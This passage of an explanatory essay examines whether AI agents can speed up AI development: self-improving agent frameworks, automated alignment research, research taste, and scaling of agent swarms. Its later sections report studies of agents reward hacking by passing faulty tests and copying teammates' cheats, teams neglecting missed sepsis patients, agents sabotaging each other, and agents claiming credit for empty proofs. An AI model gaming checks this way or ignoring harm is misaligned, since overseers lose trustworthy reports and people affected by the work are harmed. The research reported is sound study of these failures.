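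| Majority vote among a model's answers | The model's own inconsistency | A gain that ends once the answers agree |
| Self-set tasks with a reliable automatic check | The result of running a program, proof checker or game | Can compound until tasks stop getting harder or the model is too small to learn more |
| Records of real use and experiments | The outside world | Can continue, but only as fast as the world supplies results |

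Training a model on tasks it sets itself is the best candidate for rapid compounding, provided the answers can be checked reliably. The verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the model, because running a program to check an answer is just as easy whether a strong or a weak model wrote it. A better model can also write harder tasks, so the supply need not run out. AlphaZero improved this way, but no experiment with language models has yet shown k staying at one or above over many rounds. Most published experiments, though, used models far smaller than those at the frontier.

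Even if training on AI-generated data produced compounding gains, it would mainly improve skills that a computer can check, so it would strengthen the main research loop only as far as those skills help with AI research.

A loop in which a model learns from real use might also compound, because a better model attracts more users, who produce more data. But as Reed points out, this loop can run only as fast as ordinary business does.

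AI could extend the faster loop to new subjects by also writing the verifiers. Each new test suite or simulator would let models practise another kind of work. But if a model misinterprets a task, it may build the same error into the test and then train its successor to pass it.

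## Whether AI-written code speeds up the building of AI

Code is easier to check than most of what models write, because a computer can run it and measure the result. In the code loop, an agent proposes a change to a program, a test scores the new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The program may train models, do calculations on AI chips, or serve as an agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Later models train or run on the improved version. This loop already saves AI companies a lot of work, but how much each round helps the next depends on what the agents are improving.

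### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, and language models rewrite some of the better ones to produce new candidates. An evaluator then scores each candidate. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that over the previous year the AlphaEvolve system made an important matrix multiplication in Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the multiplication must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which frees 0.7% of the company's computing power.

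AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so faster Gemini training can improve AlphaEvolve itself, but this feedback is very weak. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a 1% gain in training efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points, a fifteenth of the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Such a small gain would hardly help the model find the next improvement.

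Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Efficiency has recently tripled each year, and to match that rate with improvements of 1%, people and agents would have to find about 110 a year, or one every three days or so. The labor saved in finding each improvement may therefore matter more than the improvement's size. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to tune such a calculation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

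By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain is far larger than the 1% saved on Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's code heavily. Both reports are company announcements that list successes, so readers can't tell from them how often AlphaEvolve fails.

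Other companies can now run the same kind of loop. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers and later added that it became generally available in July 2026. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still have to tell these systems what counts as better, which can take hours or months. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and set up most of the experiments within hours. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Setup is probably easiest when the only goal is to make existing code run faster.

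### Agents that rewrite their own software

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that improves its own framework. It is named after a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

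The system started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent examined the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, chose a feature to add and changed its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined an archive. The system then picked another agent from the archive to modify itself, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. Because weaker agents stayed in the archive, the system could return to an idea that proved useful only later.

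After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had built themselves more precise editing tools and had started attempting a task several times and selecting the best result.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system differed only in letting improved agents make the changes, so this is good evidence of real feedback. The comparison shows that feedback made the gains last longer, but not that it made them accelerate.

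The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout the SWE-bench run. Afterwards, the researchers put other models into both the original agent and the best evolved agent.

| Model | SWE-bench score in the original agent | Score in the evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The newer Claude model did no better than its predecessor in the original agent, but it solved three times as many tasks once it ran in the evolved one. A better framework can therefore make the next model more useful too, as a compounding loop requires, although o3-mini gained much less. The advantage may not last long, because models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, according to Anthropic, and a better framework can add little on that test.

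Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what their system can do. They suggest that future versions could rewrite the code that trains the model, but they did not try this because of the cost. Even without this training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. They also wrote the rules for choosing which agent to modify, and the system could not change those rules.

Later systems loosen some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit how it modifies itself, and has made gains in several fields. These changes give agents more to improve, but an agent that can't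 retrain its model will eventually reach the limit of what that model can do.

### A 52-fold speed-up on one task

Agents have become much better at making training code faster. On Anthropic's test of speeding up a small training program, Claude's speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Each faster version had to pass the same correctness checks. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

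Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Frontier training code probably has much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on Gemini's matrix multiplication is consistent with this, though it came from older models. Anthropic's test is better evidence of how quickly Claude has improved, since every model started from the same program.

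Suppose a real 52-fold speed-up applied to code that accounts for 20% of the cost of building a model. By Amdahl's law, the whole process then becomes

1 / (0.8 + 0.2/52) ≈ 1.24

times more efficient. The table gives the result for other shares.

| Share of the cost that agents can reduce | Overall gain at 3 times | Overall gain at 52 times | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
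| 20% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |

Making a step 3 times faster cuts the time it takes by two-thirds, and making it 52 times faster cuts it by 98%. A future model that made the step 500 times faster would save almost nothing more. Further gains require agents to take over more of the work.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI agents are speeding up the building of AI. On the most open-ended coding tasks its staff set, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. However, another instance of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, while an engineer would normally have needed two or three days. This kind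 of work has no simple score to optimize, so agents that can do it reliably could speed up much more of AI development.

### Agents as alignment researchers

Agents have also run whole research projects, mostly in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters teach a stronger one with 4 billion to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and an ideally trained student. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of the gap in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

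The agents worked for 800 hours in total, far more than the two people. They could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, so they could adapt their methods to the test. Still, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method also worked on tasks they had not used to develop it, closing 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best method closed 75% of the gap on mathematics but made the results on coding worse.

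The results did not carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues adapted one of the top methods, which had closed 78% of the gap in the original experiment, to Anthropic's own training of Claude Sonnet 4. The method raised the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted it too simply, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents developed them on. This seriously limits the code loop, because agents can try hundreds of ideas only when each trial is small and takes little compute.

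*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which the results carried over better. The team asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each method they tried was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip and had to do well on three to five benchmarks at once. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize.

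For comparison, the team asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers earned $150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts.

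A fairer test compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents did no better with the researcher's idea. They still drew heavily on published human research. When the team removed the agents' review of earlier papers, the improvement on sycophancy fell from 29% to 21% of the maximum possible, though this was a single run. Agents may therefore no longer need a researcher to suggest an approach, at least when the goal is clear and earlier work offers good starting points.

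Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of a more capable model, Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for it.

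A weaker model helping to finish its successor is what recursive self-improvement requires. However, safer behavior does not make the successor a better researcher, so this gain would speed up the next round only if alignment work was delaying new models. Existing tests could also measure the faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to judge, agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents would notice.

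### Choosing what to try

When agents can run experiments with little effort, the choice of experiments matters more. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste". The evidence on whether AI has it is mixed, partly because each study measures something different.

In Anthropic's comparison of next steps, a Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time when the researcher was about to take a detour, but preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well. At these rates, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion in more than half of all decisions only if over two-thirds of the researcher's choices were detours. The model could be very useful to a stuck researcher, but someone would still have to recognize when to follow its advice.

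*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a broader kind of judgment, whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test contained 92 pairs on which the researchers had a strong preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The other models' results were indistinguishable from guessing.

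The test is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, which implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the people and Fable 5. The commenter estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 did little written reasoning and could not search the web.

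Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on *TASTE*. The judgment that *TASTE* tests therefore does not seem to improve automatically as other abilities improve.

The results look very different when a model can run experiments and learn from them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best human expert attempt at each problem to reach the same score, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.4 times. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

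This matters for the loop because one of the main objections to a software intelligence explosion is that computing power for experiments is limited. Halving the computing a model needs per discovery has the same effect as doubling the chips available for experiments. Sherburn found that the models' advantage in computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The newest models therefore reach an expert's result much sooner, but their final scores have not accelerated and still double about every 15 months.

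*TasteVal* and *TASTE* are compatible. Sherburn chose the problems and scored models on their results, whereas Baig and colleagues scored them on agreement with people's opinions. Models may be good at working through a problem by experiment but poor at judging which problems are worth the effort. People's opinions may also be wrong.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead uses later human research as its standard. The researchers showed six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched human researchers in the broad directions they chose but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure would penalize a good idea that no human had, so it detects ordinary research skill better than originality.

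Research also involves many tasks that are neither experiments nor proposals. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How soon an improvement pays off

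The time before an improvement can help with the next one varies widely. An agent that adds a better editing tool to its own framework can use it in the next round. A faster training program helps only when the company trains another model. AlphaEvolve's improvement to a chip circuit could take effect only with the next generation of chips. Changes to an agent's own framework help soonest, but the underlying model limits their gains the most.

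Tests take time too. In 48 hours, one of Chen's agents could run at most 96 half-hour trials in a row. If each trial took two days, the same number would take more than six months. Chen and colleagues expect testing time to become a problem, because some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. They suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that agents can save long experiments for the most promising ones.

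Better research judgment would therefore save more time as tests get longer. If an expert needed all 96 two-day trials to solve a problem, a model that needed 2.3 times fewer could solve it in about 42, which would take under three months.

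## Whether more agents produce proportionally more useful work

When a test takes days and nobody can shorten it, a company can still run many tests at once by adding agents. With enough chips, it can put thousands of agents on one project. Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the number of tokens used. Whether it also doubles the amount of useful work depends mainly on how well the job divides into separate parts and whether anyone can tell good results from bad ones.

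### Errors in a chain of steps

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The job then succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). With 1,000 steps, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. A chain of agents has this problem whenever each agent uses the previous agent's work without checking it.

Checking helps a great deal. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them, the failure rate falls from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. Cutting the agent's own error rate to a tenth would have the same effect. Either change allows a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

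A checker that runs on the same model as the agent may do much worse, because it can misread the task in the same way. If it caught only half the errors, the 100-step job would succeed 61% of the time.

### Many attempts at one problem

The agents in a swarm can instead each attempt the whole problem. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

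1 − (1 − p)^N

The table shows this chance for problems of increasing difficulty.

| Number of attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

When success is unlikely, doubling the number of agents almost doubles the chance of success. Once success is nearly certain, extra agents only make it happen sooner. They still help with harder problems, but a problem that is ten times harder takes ten times as many agents. If a company's swarm grew tenfold every year, it would move one column to the right each year, so exponentially growing effort would produce steady progress.

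The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that 30 attempts will solve 96% of the problems. They will solve about 50%, and further attempts cannot raise the share above half.

Copies of one model tend to make similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another of the paper's experiments, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents that chose similar projects also ran into similar failures,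 even though they could have warned each other.

Someone also has to recognize the right answer. If 100 agents give 100 answers and nobody can tell which is correct, picking one at random is no better than asking a single agent. Pooling the answers can help, but NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* found that the average accuracy of groups peaked at 16 agents and then fell, because larger groups had more information but also more competing interpretations of it.

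A swarm of agents is well suited to searching for security flaws in software, because the code is easy to divide and a reviewer can test each finding. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The swarm, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

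The swarm therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, the two methods did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that communication made the agents more productive. The swarm did keep finding flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout a long run, which shows that returns need not diminish quickly.

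### Teams compared with single agents

Most comparisons between teams and single agents give the team more computing, which makes it hard to tell whether teamwork helped. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave both the same amount of computing. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of tasks and organized the teams in four ways. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and an aggregator combined their outputs without comparing them. In the others, a lead agent directed the team, the agents debated as equals, or the team did some of both.

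| Task | Highest reported change from a single agent | Lowest reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work on a computer | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, the score rose from 35% to 63% when a lead agent directed the others. Across all the tasks and types of team, the average relative change was −0.3%.

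Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can study a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a lead agent combines what they find. Crafting an object in Minecraft has no such natural division. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Because the token budget was fixed, the messages about these subtasks left fewer tokens for thinking.

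Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This pattern was their most robust result, though the exact threshold is uncertain because it comes from six benchmarks and models released in 2025 or earlier. The pattern suggests that better models make teams unnecessary for today's tasks, but companies may still want teams for harder tasks on which those models often fail.

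Kim and colleagues found that the work of coordinating agents grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, while a team with a lead agent took about 28 and succeeded equally often. By the formula they fitted to their results, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. When they varied team size from one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

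Checking greatly reduced wasted work. By one measure based on the tokens agents used, teams without any checking amplified errors 17-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a lead agent. Teams' final failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents, so the 17-fold figure doesn't mean they got 17 times as many answers wrong.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens, so the total rose faster than the number of agents. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which argued that adding people to a late project makes it later.

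The best team sizes in these studies range from about five to 16, but each applies to one kind of task and one way of organizing the agents. The bug-hunting swarm worked well with 45. The studies therefore don't establish a general limit on team size, but they are evidence that a company can't assume a larger team will do more.

### When agents depend on each other's work

Dependencies between steps limit how much a swarm of agents can speed up a job. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates swarms on tasks in which each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a job has 100 one-hour steps, and the longest sequence of dependent steps contains 20 of them. One agent would take 100 hours, and a swarm of any size would take at least 20, so even a million agents could finish the job at most five times as fast as one. This limit is like Amdahl's law, with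 the longest sequence of dependent steps in place of the work that AI can't speed up.

Large software projects have many such dependencies, and agents working on them at the same time also interfere with one another. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. As the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, the share of proposed changes that made it into the final game fell, most steeply for the older models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but most were never added, often because they conflicted with one another.

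Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided such conflicts, but only because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5, the newest of the models, was the only one whose agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Even so, the games had incomprehensible interfaces and didn't run at a playable speed.

Better organization can make a larger difference. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the coding company Cursor had two versions of its swarm build SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet. Cursor then scored them on millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know about this test.

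In both versions, planner agents divided up the job and worker agents wrote the code. The new version also had shared records of design decisions, a neutral agent to resolve conflicting changes, a way to split files that had grown too large, and several kinds of review. The table compares the two versions running on the same model, Grok 4.5.

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Stopped before two hours of work | Four hours |
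| Changes to the code | 68,000 | About one-seventieth of the old swarm's rate |
| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main components of the program | 54, including three that did the same kind of job | 9 |

The new swarm passed 80% of the tests within its four hours and later passed them all. Counting changes would have made the old swarm look about 70 times as productive, but most of its activity was agents undoing or colliding with each other's work. Lines of code were also a poor measure of useful work. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines for the core of the program and the new one needed 9,908.

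Lin also found that only a few decisions needed a frontier model. Running every agent on GPT-5.5 cost $10,565. Using Opus 4.8 as the planner and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model, for the rest cost $1,339 and produced similar quality. Opus 4.8 generated a small fraction of the tokens in that run but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost. A company could therefore add many cheaper agents without getting much more of the judgment its projects depend on.

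Cursor sells coding agents, so it has an interest in the result. The task also suited agents unusually well. The manual describes in detail what the program must do, every query has a correct answer, and SQLite's public source code was probably in the models' training data. Rewriting an existing program has similar advantages, because the old version and its tests define what the new one should do. A company that wants something new has few of these advantages.

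### Speed or ability

Naam concludes from evidence like this that swarms add more speed than ability. He writes that gains on harder problems "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate". He thinks models of recursive self-improvement assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found. He also doubts that even billions of copies of today's AI models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

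The arithmetic of parallel attempts supports part of this. If it takes ten times as many agents to solve problems one step harder on the table's scale, returns diminish even when every agent works independently. If the agents share a blind spot, adding more brings no further returns. However, Naam extrapolates to a billion agents from experiments with far fewer, and he says there is less data than he would like.

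The largest test so far came in September 2026, when AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The AI system constructed a flow that breaks down under a smooth external force.

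OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down. This made the groups' attempts more varied than those of identical agents with identical instructions. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents working at once.

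The agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents, or about 48,000 tokens per message. The agents therefore seem to have spent most of their effort on the mathematics rather than on coordination.

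Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff chose the problems after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of them. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to other groups. Partway through, they switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained for longer.

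The result is clear evidence against the idea that swarms are useful only for easy problems. It is weaker evidence of how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI describes the new model as a "step change", and the Euler result shows that this model could solve a very hard problem with a hundredth as many agents. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the number of agents, OpenAI would have to test the same problem and hints with 100 agents running the new model, and with 10,000 running an older one. It has not reported either experiment.

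Rough estimates of how long one agent would have needed to do the same work range from two months to a century. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours without any duplication, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. If instead each doubling of the number of agents raised the pace by only 23%, as in the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, 10,000 agents would work about 16 times as fast as one, and a single agent would need about two months. If two months is right, the swarm saved some time on a problem that one agent could have solved. If a century is right, Naam's distinction between speed and ability hardly matters, because nobody would wait that long for an answer.

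The same uncertainty affects the growth equation. Most models treat λ, the exponent for extra researchers, as constant. If it falls as the number of agents rises, r falls too, and a loop that starts above the threshold could drop below it just because more agents were added. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters need to know how quickly technology produces research effort and how quickly it improves society's ability to use a lot of that effort at once. The essay still concludes that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but that its timing is harder to predict than the usual models suggest.

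Faster or more capable agents would avoid much of this problem. An agent that thinks twice as fast shortens every step in a sequence, including steps that a second agent couldn't help with, and a more capable agent can solve problems its predecessor never could. The delegation loop therefore looks weak without better models.

### Mistakes that spread between agents

The formulas for chains and parallel attempts treat each agent's error rate as fixed, but agents that see one another's work can learn bad habits from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail that test. Their instructions were not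 to write code aimed at specific tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the increase appeared after agents saw a single example. The agents may have learned from the record what the system allowed, but they also got a working method from it, which honest solutions could not provide.

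Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

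Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat.

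These results have important limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. No agent cheated on the second problem the networks tackled. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and always reported the faulty test, but another study that Vaid cites found the older Opus 4.7 more likely to copy cheats than GPT-5.5. How often agents in a swarm cheat may therefore depend heavily on the model and the setting.

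Mistakes that spread between agents are especially harmful when a company measures output by the number of accepted tasks, because one successful cheat can raise that number while the amount of useful work falls. Extra agents also become less valuable as a safeguard, since agents that have copied the same cheat won't catch each other's mistakes. This can happen even in mathematics when a weak check decides who gets credit. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a simulated mathematics conference at which Google DeepMind's agents spread a trick for getting credit for empty proofs, while others reported it.

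Agents can also neglect a problem because each treats it as someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, and the researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

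Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and by about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The teams' programs cost less to use, but single agents usually avoided trading missed cases for lower cost. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it missed patients, they were also more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to someone else.

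Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that this diffusion of responsibility accounts for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Single agents scored 24 points higher on average across the models, but 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This statistical estimate relies on another model's reading of the transcripts. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behavior explained much less.

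Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

Teams can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all shared favored the wrong choice, and the facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

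Some of these failures may become less common as models improve. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many teams have relied on elaborate instructions to models never trained for teamwork, and expects this to change. Mythos 5's result on shared decisions is encouraging. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents with orders to convert the same program into different languages began to sabotage one another. Most of these conflicts between older models ended by force or never ended, while 98% of those between Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce.

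More capable models do not reliably work better in teams. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

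## Whether checking can keep pace with AI-made code and text

Companies can't reliably predict how a team of agents will behave, so someone has to check what the agents produce. That was manageable when agents wrote little of the world's software. By September 2026, agents were starting more than 40% of the changes proposed on GitHub, the platform where most programmers store and share code. If checking grows more slowly than output, the work people can rely on will grow only as fast as the checking.

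### The volume of code

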